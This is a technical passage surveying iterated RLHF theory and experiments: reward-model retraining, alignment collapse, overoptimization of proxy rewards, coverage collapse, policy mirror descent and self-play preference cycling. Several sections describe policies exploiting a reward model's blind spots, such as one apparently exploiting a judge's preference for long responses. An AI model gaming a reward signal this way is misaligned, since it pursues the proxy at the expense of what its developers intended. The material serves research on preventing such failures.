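New labels on the current policy's responses can fill such gaps. In the three-response example with η = 1, six rounds on the faulty proxy raise the bad response's probability to 80%, so new labels would cover it well. If the retrained reward model is exactly right, each later round lowers the log-odds of the bad response against the good one by 2, whereas each faulty round raised them by 1. Three correct rounds therefore cancel the six faulty ones, and the expected true reward reaches 0.98. With exact rounds, the policy always recovers from a temporary error as long as the good responses keep some probability.

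Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how retraining can fail in a game where the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to labels on the policy's responses. The gradient of the policy's long-run reward combines the usual gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, with a steering term, which reflects how current responses change the later reward model. If the labels are accurate scores, training on an overrated response tends to lower the scores of similar responses, so a policy that accounted for this would gain less from producing it. Standard iterated RLHF omits the steering term. The policy then exploits the reward model's blind spots, and Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argue that retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce the errors, a failure they call alignment collapse. The steering term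 has the same form whether the reference is fixed or reset, so neither choice removes the problem.

Accurate labels on bad responses can fail to correct a reward model with too little capacity, because it has to trade accuracy on some responses against accuracy on others. A model with enough capacity would learn from them. Gauthier and colleagues found in experiments with small networks that collapse was particularly likely when the reward model could not represent the true reward. A penalty that approximates the missing term prevented collapse in controlled environments and improved responses from a one-billion-parameter language model.

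Two other papers also treat retraining as necessary but insufficient in its usual form. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations so it can track changes in the policy during every round. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, and reports that earlier algorithms of this type collapsed after some number of batches. A slight change to the policy update prevented the collapse without requiring a lower learning rate.

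### Experiments over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the most systematic test. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and a new proxy model provided the reward for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Nearly all configurations used eight random seeds.

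The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round when each reward model was trained on all labels so far and each round restarted from the supervised base model. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the base model exceeded about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at such divergences for every way of combining the labels. Improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

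Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. When the reward models were small, averaging the scores of all reward models so far did not clearly beat using the latest one. This may be because the models had shared errors, which averaging would not cancel, or because the older models were less accurate on the current policy's responses. With larger reward models, averaging did almost as well as pooling the labels.

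The starting point of each round mattered most for recovery, and restarting from the base model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of sampling labels, policies that restarted from the base model improved in every round. Starting from an interpolation between the previous round's initial and final weights led to steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

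This differs from the exact rounds above, which recover as soon as the reward model is right. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which left the policies so concentrated that further training could barely change them. The result also concerns the starting point more than the reference policy, because the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001. A divergence of 200 subtracted just 0.02 from the reward, so the number of training steps probably limited each round more than the penalty did.

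Fu and Xue (2026) studied errors in the labels instead, in *TPMM-DPO*. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, using the policy from each round as the reference for the next. They labelled the pairs with a gold reward model, then flipped a random share of the labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which another language model judged the trained policy's response better than the base model's.

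| Share of flipped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Flipping 70% of labels reverses the majority preference on every pair. This error is shared across pairs, and the policy gets worse in each round, as the sum of rewards predicts. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and the win rate barely moves. The declines at 10% and 30% are harder to explain. If raters prefer y with probability 0.75, flipping 10% of labels lowers this to 0.70, so the labels still favor y. With enough labels and exact rounds, such noise would slow progress without reversing it. The declines therefore probably come from fitting a finite set of wrong labels, or from other errors in training. With 1,000 test prompts, the drop from 61.5 to 59.7 is close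 to sampling error, but on prompts from a different dataset the win rate fell from 57.4 to 51.1.

Fu and Xue reduced the decline by using a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far as the next reference. With 10% of labels flipped, the third-round win rate rose from 59.7 to 63.7 with equal weights and to 68.4 with learned ones. With no labels flipped, learned weights raised the third-round win rate from 63.9 to 70.8, so cancelling label noise cannot be the only benefit.

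### Fixed anchors and early stopping

One remedy is to keep the base model as the reference in every round, and another is to reset the reference but stop early. On a fixed proxy, both produce policies on the same path, so neither can achieve a true reward above 0.49 in the three-response example. Keeping the base model as the reference with η = 2.84 holds the policy at that peak without having to choose when to stop, but it still requires choosing η.

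In *Rate or Fate?*, a 2026 analysis of training with noisy rewards, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference pulls the log-odds of bad responses back towards their original value, at a speed proportional to the distance. If the proxy pushes these log-odds up at a constant rate, the two effects balance at a finite distance from the base model, and the bad responses don't take over.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides a theoretical case for staying close to the base model, with a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. For single responses, the bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part that is proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. Measure each reward's gain over the base model in units of its standard deviation there, and let ρ > 0 be the correlation of the two rewards under the base model. Then

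true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

where χ² = Σ_y (π(y) − π_0(y))²/π_0(y) measures the distance from the base model. In the example, the bound guarantees an unstandardized gain of 0.10 at tη = 1, where the actual gain is 0.12. At tη = 5 it guarantees no gain, and the true reward has indeed fallen below its starting value. Between these points the KL divergence rises from 0.08 to 4.2, while χ² rises from 0.2 to 343. The χ² distance is more sensitive to a rare response that becomes common, which is what makes this proxy dangerous.

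A stronger anchor gives more protection against a bad proxy, but it also limits the gain from a good one. If the example's proxy were perfect, an anchor with η = 2.84 would hold the expected true reward at 0.65, while three rounds with resets at the same step size would raise it above 0.99. If the covariance is already negative under the base model, every small step lowers the true reward. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, reducing optimization pressure does not repair an unreliable reward signal.

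Choosing η or the stopping point requires some measurement of the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues estimate the best setting from a one-time sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends using held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts alongside the reward model's score. The measurements have to include responses from later policies, because the base model may almost never produce the response that causes the problem.

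Some evidence points against keeping the reference fixed. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) updated the reference during training on a fixed preference dataset and got better responses at the same KL divergence from the base model. They suggest that DPO's loss becomes too flat to reverse an early shift of probability towards responses outside the dataset, and that updating the reference restores the loss's curvature. This problem arises as training approaches a round's solution, so it would not occur if each round were solved exactly.

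## Rounds that are solved only approximately

Developers approximate each round by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them and taking gradient steps on the network's weights. These steps use only the sampled responses and stop short of the round's exact solution, so each new reference policy contains some error.

Sampling alone can create a feedback loop. A response with a probability of 1% is missing from a batch of 64 about half the time (0.99^64 ≈ 0.53). If training then makes the sampled responses more likely, the missing one becomes less likely to appear in the next batch.

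### Lock-in from finite samples

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied this loop with a short list of responses, noiseless rewards between 0 and 1, and one sampled response per update. With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient update is the exponential tilt and always converges to the best response. The sampled version estimates the rewards as r(y)/π(y) for the sampled response and zero for all others. This estimate is correct on average because rare responses get a larger weight when they appear. But Mei and colleagues prove that the sampled version still has a positive probability of converging to any given response, including the worst.

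Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy starts at 50/50, and η = 1. Each exact round raises the log-odds of the better response by 0.5. In the sampled version, the worse response is sampled first half the time. Its logit then rises by its reward divided by its probability, 0.5/0.5 = 1, which raises its probability to 73%. A second consecutive draw of the worse response raises its probability to 84%, and a third raises it to 91%. Multiplying the probabilities of drawing the worse response in every round shows that about 24% of runs never sample the better one.

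In this example every reward is positive, so sampling a response always raises its logit. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards changes that, because sampling a response that scores below the baseline lowers its probability. The choice of baseline also matters for lock-in, which noise in the gradient does not fully explain. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared two baselines that give the gradient estimate the same variance. With the lower one, policies quickly committed to a single, sometimes suboptimal response. The paper also proves that the natural policy gradient can fail even with the baseline that minimizes variance, while some larger baselines guarantee convergence to the best response.

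The ordinary policy gradient is slower, but it keeps every update bounded because it multiplies each logit's update by the response's probability, which cancels the division by π(y). Mei and colleagues show that its sampled version converges in probability to the best response. They also prove that any method that learns only from its own samples can converge faster than 1/t only if it sometimes fails to reach the best response.

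Later work allows noisy rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled policy gradient converges to the best response at any constant learning rate α, the size of a single gradient step. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves the same for a continuous-time model in which no two responses have the same expected reward. But a large α can produce long plateaus, because the policy quickly puts most of its probability on one response and the gradient then becomes small.

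Convergence to the best response can take an extremely long time. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers a best response that beats the runner-up by a small gap Δ, alongside many much worse responses. Both good responses gain probability as the others lose it, but noise determines which gains faster. By the time the bad responses have nearly vanished, one of the two has almost all the probability, and it may be the wrong one. Unless the learning rate α is of order Δ² or smaller, the expected loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps over a very long horizon. For a gap of 0.01, that means a learning rate of order 0.0001. With only two responses, α only needs to be slightly smaller than Δ. Lattimore proves these results for a continuous-time approximation that he believes is accurate, but he does not prove its accuracy.

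### Coverage collapse with exact gradients

A policy can also lose its best responses without sampling noise. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on. In their example, the best response has a reward of 1 and a base-model probability of 1/6. A runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a probability of 1/3, and at least 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining probability of 1/2. The goal is an expected reward within ε of the maximum. The best response is easy to find by sampling, since 25 samples from the base model contain it 99% of the time.

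The difficulty arises because the ordinary gradient multiplies each response's advantage over the average reward by its probability. With ε = 0.01, the average reward at the start is 0.49. Per unit of learning rate, the best response's logit rises by 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085 and the runner-up's by 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16. The runner-up therefore gains more probability, which makes the next step even more unequal. Expected reward still rises, because probability is leaving the worthless responses. Once those are nearly gone, the best response's advantage is only about 0.03, and the gradient multiplies it by a probability that has become very small. The reward curve then goes flat, although the policy has settled on the runner-up. The exact tilt avoids this problem because it raises the best response's logit by more than the runner-up's in every round, whatever their probabilities.

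Huang and colleagues call this loss coverage collapse. Their theorem covers every ε up to 1/64, every α up to 1/5 and every strength of KL penalty towards the base model. Before the policy can get within ε of the optimum and stay there, the probability of the best response must fall to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)), and training takes at least

e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630α√ε)

gradient steps. At α = 1/5, this lower bound is about one step for ε = 0.01, 680 steps for ε = 0.001 and 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. It therefore matters only when the goal is a very small shortfall. Without a KL penalty, the bound grows with e^(1/(16ε)) instead and already exceeds 10^25 steps at ε = 0.001.

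A simulation shows a milder version at moderate accuracy. Huang and colleagues widened the gap between the top two rewards to 0.2 and lowered the best response's initial probability to 1/16 to make the plateau easier to see. REINFORCE with a penalty towards the base model first reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

### Why a penalty towards the base model gives little protection

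The penalty that keeps the policy near the base model also determines where training converges, so it does not necessarily preserve the best response. In the theorem's example, the best response starts half as probable as the runner-up and must end at least twice as probable, so its odds against the runner-up must at least quadruple. The tilt multiplies these odds by e^(3εη), so η must be at least ln 4/(3ε). For ε = 0.01, this means η must be at least 46, and the penalty weight 1/η can be at most 0.022. With η = 1, the best response would end with barely more than half the runner-up's probability.

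At a weight of 0.022, the penalty for losing the best response is only 0.004, because removing it entirely and scaling up the other responses gives a KL divergence of ln(6/5), or 0.18. The penalty does favor the response more as it becomes rarer. If its odds against the runner-up fall by a factor of a thousand, the penalty is equivalent to adding 0.15 to its reward advantage. But the gradient also multiplies this correction by the response's current probability, so the correction has the least effect when the response is rarest.

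### Approximate policy mirror descent

Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference instead, in a scheme they call approximate policy mirror descent. Each round has two steps:

1. Make the latest policy π_t the reference, which sets the exact tilt π_t exp(ηr)/Z as the round's target.
2. Run an inner loop of gradient steps until the new policy is close to that target.

With repeated rounds, the KL penalty can be strong because no single round has to move the policy far. Each round's target stays close to its starting point, where the gradient is still informative, and resetting the reference policy between rounds removes the limit on the total distance.

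The guarantee depends on how accurately each inner loop finds its target. For T rounds, it requires

KL(π_{t+1} || target) ≤ 1/(64 C_base T² log(eT)).

The factors C_base and T² follow from how errors accumulate. If every round lowers the best response's probability by a fraction 1/T, the losses over T rounds compound to a constant factor. For a response with probability 1/C_base, a change of that size corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1/(2C_base T²). When every round meets the tolerance, the final shortfall in expected reward is at most

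log(2C_base)/(ηT),

which is the exact rate with an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm. On most prompts, every policy along the way also produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does.

The theorem requires a strict tolerance. With C_base = 6, η = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, it requires 249 rounds, each with a divergence of at most about 6 × 10^(−9) from its target.

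The inner loop of Huang and colleagues' algorithm, PPO-NoClip, draws a batch of responses from π_t and takes many gradient steps on it. Because the policy moves away from π_t during these steps, each response is weighted by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under π_t. A strong penalty lets them bound these importance weights and how far the current policy's probabilities fall below the target's. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε and the number of steps per round as 1/ε², so the total number of steps grows as 1/ε³, up to constants and logarithms. On their example, REINFORCE with a fixed reference needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε.

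Under the proven bounds, the difference between these growth rates matters only when ε is very small. With the hidden constants in ε^(−3) set to 1, the lower bound for REINFORCE at α = 1/5 exceeds ε^(−3) only when ε is below about 0.00008, or about 0.003 without a KL penalty. The hidden constants are not small, since the bound on the importance weights is e^8, or about 3,000.

The simulation gives better evidence of a benefit at ordinary accuracy. With a reset every 100 gradient steps and η ≈ 0.78, the policy reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps, in its 30th round. Exact tilts would also have taken 30 rounds, so these inner loops were nearly exact. With a reset every 10 steps, the policy needed 52 rounds but only 520 steps. Solving each round less accurately therefore took less than a fifth of the steps in this simulation, although we would expect the opposite from the theorem's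 tolerance.

Shortening the inner loop further eventually removes the benefit of the penalty. At the start of a round, the policy equals its reference, so the gradient of the KL divergence is zero. If the reference resets after every gradient step, the penalty has no effect and the procedure is plain REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues note that inner loops of one to four gradient steps are common in practice.

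### What clipping adds to the KL penalty

PPO normally limits the influence of large importance weights by clipping them to a fixed interval. Huang and colleagues find that clipping and a KL penalty serve different purposes, although PPO's designers introduced clipping as an alternative to the penalty. The penalty determines the round's target and makes it easy to reach. Clipping limits how much a few heavily weighted responses can distort the estimate from a finite batch, so the batch size needed no longer depends on how large the weights become.

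For PPO-Lite, a clipped variant, the narrowest clipping interval guaranteed to leave the target unclipped runs from e^(−2ηR) to e^(2ηR), where R bounds the size of the rewards. With η = 1/R, this is roughly 0.14 to 7.4. A stronger penalty allows a narrower interval, so the paper recommends tuning the two together. The sample guarantee holds for any network that can represent every round's target, but it assumes, without showing how, that the inner loop finds a near-optimal solution. Whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse remains open.

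### Squared-loss methods and the mean-reward baseline

Other methods aim at the same target with a regression. They start from the same rearrangement of the tilt as DPO:

(1/η) log(π_new(y)/π_t(y)) = r(y) − b*, where b* = (1/η) log Z.

One can therefore fit the log-ratio on the left to the reward minus b* with a squared loss. This requires no importance weights, and the log-ratio replaces an explicit KL penalty.

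Computing b* requires Z, which nobody can compute. The developers of the Kimi language models have used the mean reward under π_t instead of b*. Huang and colleagues show that this adds a second term to the loss, (1/η²) KL(π_t || π)², which penalizes moving away from π_t. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 1 and each starts with probability 50%. At η = 1, the exact tilt raises the better response to 73%, while minimizing the loss with the mean baseline raises it to 71%. At η = 3, the figures are 95% and 90%.

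The bias slows the ascent without changing its direction. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the minimizer still multiplies the probabilities of higher-reward responses by larger factors. With exact minimization over all distributions, the rounds therefore still converge to the reward modes. However, the guarantee requires more rounds, because η must shrink with √ε to keep the bias small.

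Alternatively, one can estimate b* from extra samples, since Z is the average of exp(ηr) over responses from π_t. REBEL does not need b*, because it fits the difference between the log-ratios of two responses to the difference between their rewards, and b* cancels as it does in DPO. The table shows how the requirements in each guarantee grow as ε shrinks, omitting logarithms and all other factors.

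| Method | Treatment of b* | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | does not need it | ε^(−3) | ε^(−3) |
| Kimi-style, mean reward | replaces it with the mean | ε^(−3.5) | ε^(−3.5) |
| Kimi-style, estimated b* | estimates it from extra samples | ε^(−3) | ε^(−4) |
| REBEL, both responses from π_t | cancels it | ε^(−3) | ε^(−3) |

These are upper bounds, so they do not establish which method is fastest. The mean baseline makes the loss convex in the setting that Huang and colleagues analyze, and they cite math-reasoning experiments in which training was more stable with it than with an estimated b*.

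### Which pairs to compare in online DPO

Online DPO also fits log-ratios, but usually keeps the base model as the reference. Huang and colleagues warn that online DPO is prone to coverage collapse when the pairs come from the current policy, since it has the same optimum as the penalized objective with a fixed reference. They do not prove a lower bound for the DPO loss itself.

The choice of pairs greatly affects the speed of convergence. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze DPO with exact gradients, a fixed reference, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate logit for each response. If both responses in each pair are drawn uniformly from all responses, the largest error in any reward difference implied by the policy is at most 0.588^T after T gradient steps. In the coverage-collapse example at ε = 0.01 and η = 46, twelve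 steps are enough to bring all log-odds within 0.1 of the DPO optimum. A fixed reference alone therefore does not cause slow convergence. The slow cases also have gradients that depend on how often the current policy produces each response.

Uniform sampling works only in theory, because almost every possible text is gibberish. In practice, Shi and colleagues treat the available responses as the set to sample from.

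They also design samplers that make DPO converge faster. DPO's loss responds weakly to errors on pairs with a large reward gap, because the logistic function is flat there. The new samplers mix uniform pairs with pairs that are likely to have such a gap. For the latter, they draw one response in proportion to (π/π_ref)^(1/η) and the other in proportion to its inverse. All errors then shrink at the same rate, and a suitable learning rate cancels them up to a quadratic remainder, so each step roughly squares the error. With noisy gradients, the typical error is instead guaranteed to fall to at most 14 times the noise level, provided the noise is small enough. A practical version improved on standard DPO by 7.4% on one dataset and 5.4% on another. All these samplers lead to the same DPO optimum, so the theorems concern only how fast a round approaches it.

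### How far the guarantees reach

The complete guarantees for approximate policy mirror descent assume softmax-linear policies, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features, its logit is a weighted sum of them, and training changes only the weights. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. An exact round then adds η times the reward's weights to the policy's weights, so the policy can always represent the target exactly. Language-model training usually changes the features as well, and nothing ensures that the network can represent each round's target. The tolerance theorem applies to any policies, but if the network can't represent the target, it may be impossible to meet the theorem's tolerance.

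Shared features can help with the sampling problem, because a gradient step on one response also changes the probabilities of similar, unsampled responses. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that, under conditions on the features, the sampled policy gradient converges to the optimum at any constant learning rate. This is also a long-run result, so it does not rule out long plateaus.

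The lower bound concerns one constructed example, in which the runner-up is nearly as good as the best response and twice as likely at the start. Huang and colleagues expect the same collapse in more complex settings, but their theorem does not show how often it occurs in language models. Their analysis also treats a whole response as a single choice, whereas real responses consist of many tokens, and the probability ratios for whole responses can be very large.

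Preserving coverage is also different from preserving diversity. In the earlier three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2, exact rounds improve the coverage constant from 10 to 1 while the policy concentrates on a single response. The guarantee protects only the total probability of the responses with the highest reward. If the developers then retrain the reward model and a different response gets the highest reward, its probability may already be close to zero. Recovering from that point can be hard, as it was for Wolf and colleagues' policies, which could barely change once their entropy had fallen.

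Approximate rounds may eliminate some of the responses that tie for the highest reward. Exact rounds preserve the relative frequencies of tied responses, but the ordinary gradient raises the logit of a tied response with probability 0.2 twice as fast as that of one with probability 0.1. Running the inner loop to convergence corrects this imbalance. If the loop stops early, resetting the reference carries the imbalance into the next round, and later rounds don't restore the base model's relative frequencies.

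## Rounds on pairwise preferences with no anchor: why the policies can cycle

The loops so far score responses with a reward. A loop can also work from comparisons alone and score each response by how often it beats the current policy. Suppose again that every round is exact and resets the reference, and that the current policy π_t also supplies the opponents. Each round is then an IPO update in which π_t is both the reference and the sampling distribution:

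π_{t+1} ∝ π_t × exp(ηPπ_t).

Each entry of Pπ_t is a response's win rate, the probability that it beats a response drawn from π_t. This win rate can change when the policy changes, whereas a fixed reward gives a response the same score in every round.

### Self-play preference optimization

Two groups independently proposed this update under the same name, self-play preference optimization. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) abbreviated it as SPO and tested it on simulated robots. Their preference scale runs from −1 to 1, so their step size is half of η. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) abbreviated it as SPPO and applied it to language models. Game theorists call the same rule Hedge, or multiplicative weights.

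Wu and colleagues approximate a round by sampling five responses per prompt from π_t. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares each response with all five, and the average is that response's estimated win rate. They train on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, using a squared loss to fit log(π(y)/π_t(y)) to η × (win rate − 1/2). The exact target is η × win rate − log Z, so they replace log Z with η/2. Since a policy beats itself exactly half the time on average, this replacement is the mean-reward baseline of the previous section.

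As with rewards, the exponents add. Let π̄_T be the average of the policies π_0 to π_{T−1}. After T rounds,

π_T ∝ π_0 × exp(ηTPπ̄_T).

The latest policy is therefore the base model tilted towards responses that beat the average of all past policies. The total step size keeps growing, so even a small difference in win rates against that average eventually has a large effect.

### When one response beats all the others

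Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward has a higher win rate against every opponent than any other response does. Each round therefore raises its log-odds under the policy, relative to every other response, and the loop converges to it at any step size. Chen and colleagues prove convergence to a single response for a broader class of preferences, in which higher-ranked responses do at least as well as lower-ranked ones against every opponent. They also show that, from some round on, the policy's entropy falls every round.

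Win rates compress large reward differences, so self-play progresses more slowly than optimizing the reward directly at the same η. In the earlier example, A starts at 10% and has a reward advantage of ln 3 over B, so it beats B 75% of the time. Each round of self-play raises the log-odds of A by 0.25η, compared with 1.1η under the fixed reward. With η = 1, five rounds bring A to 28% with self-play and 96% with the fixed reward.

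A Condorcet winner can exist without a Bradley–Terry model, and always producing it is still the Nash equilibrium. Suppose that the winner c beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + m. Its win rate against π_t is then at least 1/2 + m(1 − π_t(c)). For η below 1, the inequality e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² gives log Z ≤ η/2 + η² × variance of the win rates, and this variance is at most 1 − π_t(c). One round therefore raises log π(c) by at least

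η(m − η)(1 − π_t(c)).

If η is smaller than the margin m, the winner gains probability in every round until it has all the probability. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example, where A beats B and C 60% of the time each and B beats C 90% of the time, A's win rate minus B's is 0.1 − 0.4π_t(C), so B gains on A only while C has more than 25% of the probability. From a uniform start with η = 1, ten times the margin, C falls below 25% after two rounds and A overtakes B in the fifth. A single IPO round ends with B still ahead.

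### Rock-paper-scissors: the distance from equilibrium grows

Now suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with probability 1/2 + a. The Nash equilibrium is the uniform policy u. If the loop starts at u, it stays there, because every response beats u with probability 1/2. If it starts at any other policy that gives every response some probability, each round moves the policy further from u.

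The proof measures distance by KL(u || π_t). Substituting the update, one round changes this distance by

KL(u || π_{t+1}) − KL(u || π_t) = log Z_t − η × (average of the three win rates).

The unweighted average of the three win rates is 1/2 against any opponent, because each opposing response has one response that beats it, one that loses to it by the same margin, and one that ties. The distance therefore grows if log Z_t exceeds η/2. Z_t is the average of exp(η × win rate) over responses from π_t, and by Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average win rate of π_t against itself is 1/2, so Z_t ≥ exp(η/2), with equality only if all three win rates are the same. They are the same only at u, so the distance grows everywhere else.

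Among policies between any two positive distances from u, the growth in distance per round has a positive minimum, so the policy eventually leaves every such band. The distance therefore tends to infinity, and the smallest of the three probabilities gets arbitrarily close to zero.

The same proof covers any preference game with a Nash equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. Every response then wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium, and so does every policy. The proof doesn't apply when there is a Condorcet winner, because the equilibrium then wins more than half the time against every other policy, and that advantage can outweigh the growth in log Z.

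Near the equilibrium u, the policies spiral outward. To first order, each round adds to the deviation from u a perpendicular vector ηa/√3 times as long. This multiplies the deviation's length by √(1 + η²a²/3) and turns its direction by arctan(ηa/√3). With a = 0.3 and η = 1, the deviation grows by about 1.5% per round and completes a full turn in about 37 rounds, ending 72% larger. With η reduced to 0.1, a full turn takes 363 rounds and the deviation grows by 5.6% per turn, so smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Chen and colleagues derive the same multiplier as part of a general stability condition, which an unanchored loop violates at every step size.

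A larger step makes the whole pattern visible within a few rounds. The table uses a = 0.3 and η = 5, with a base model that plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Win rate against previous policy | Win rate against base model | KL(u ‖ π_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 50.0% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 55.2% | 56.3% | 0.35 |
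| 4 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 54.1% | 56.8% | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 58.9% | 43.0% | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 52.6% | 39.3% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 60.5% | 45.6% | 1.58 |

After ten rounds, rock is again the most common response, but the policy has almost lost paper.

### Every policy beats the one before it

In the table, each policy beats its predecessor more than half the time, even while the policies get worse against the base model. This holds for all preferences, cyclic or not. Within a single round the opponent is fixed, so the win rates act as a fixed reward, and an exact tilt cannot lower the expected reward. The old policy's expected win rate against itself is 1/2, so the new policy's is at least 1/2. The earlier formula for the gain in reward gives the exact amount:

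P(π_{t+1} beats π_t) = 1/2 + (1/η) [KL(π_{t+1} || π_t) + KL(π_t || π_{t+1})].

The right-hand side contains only the step size and the distance between the two policies. For exact rounds, a win rate of 58.9% against the last checkpoint therefore measures how far the policy moved, and a policy that cycles scores as well as one that approaches an optimum.

Near the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium with a = 0.3 and η = 1, a policy loses to its successors for the next 18 rounds, roughly half a cycle, and then beats those 19 to 36 rounds later. Comparing each checkpoint with the base model and many earlier checkpoints would reveal such a cycle. The most informative test is to search for the opponent that beats the current policy most often, because at an equilibrium no opponent wins more than half the time.

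Wu and colleagues compared the policies from three rounds of DPO, IPO and SPPO with PairRM as the judge, and newer policies beat older ones for all three methods. For the reason above, wins over the immediate predecessor are weak evidence of progress. Wins over policies from two or three rounds earlier are better evidence, but PairRM had also supplied the training labels. PairRM preferred the third IPO policy to the third SPPO policy, whereas GPT-4 preferred the SPPO policy. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long responses.

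### The average policy converges

The average iterate does approach the equilibrium. The usual measure of its remaining distance is the duality gap, which for a policy π is

gap(π) = max P(π' beats π) − min P(π beats π'),

where π' ranges over all policies. One player's win is the other's loss, so the gap equals twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds 1/2. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If it is 0.02, no opponent wins more than 51% of the time.

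A bound on the gap follows from the fact that no probability exceeds one. Take any response y. Its log-probability after T rounds is log π_0(y), plus η times the sum of its win rates, minus the sum of the log Z_t, and this total is at most zero. Hoeffding's lemma gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging and dividing by ηT leaves

P(y beats π̄_T) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/π_0(y))/(ηT) + η/8.

The middle term shrinks with more rounds, while the last one requires a small step size. Let L be the largest value of log(1/π_0(y)) over all responses. Choosing η = √(8L/T) balances the two terms and gives

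gap(π̄_T) ≤ √(2L/T).

Wu and colleagues prove the same 1/√T rate for exact rounds with η proportional to 1/√T. Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result that holds for any learning rule with vanishing average regret. Regret is the total score a player loses by not using the best fixed strategy from the start. In classical theory, when two players with such rules compete, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues observe that in a symmetric game, two players with the same rule and starting point make identical moves, so one policy playing against itself is enough. They also prove a faster rate, proportional to 1/T up to logarithmic factors, when one policy clearly beats all others.

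In the example with η = 5, averaging the base model and the next eleven policies gives 30% rock, 29% paper and 41% scissors. The best opponent against this mixture always plays rock and wins 53.7% of the time. The policy after eleven rounds plays rock 88% of the time, and an opponent that always plays paper beats it 73% of the time.

The guaranteed rate is slow. With three equally likely responses, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.02 takes about 5,500 rounds. If some response has a base-model probability of one in a million, it takes about 69,000. After three rounds with such a response, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, so it guarantees nothing.

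### The policy in the proof and the policy that developers keep

Wu and colleagues trained for three rounds and presented the third policy as the final result, although their theorem concerns the mixture. They also set η to 1,000, whereas the theorem requires a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. An exact round with η = 1,000 would move nearly all probability to the responses with the highest win rates. In practice, each round was a single pass over 20,000 prompts at a low learning rate, which presumably kept the policy far from that target. *RSPO* (2025) describes SPPO as converging to the Nash equilibrium, which is true of the mixture but not, in general, of the last policy.

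Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that without an anchor the average policy converges but the last one cycles around the equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, they found that the last policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods stayed far from equilibrium. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that the last policy converges, but only with a penalty for moving away from a fixed policy. Their bound grows without limit as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

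| Work | Policy in the convergence proof | Policy that the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | average | best single policy on validation data |
| Wu and colleagues | average | last |
| Zhang and colleagues | average, and also the last one with an anchor | last |

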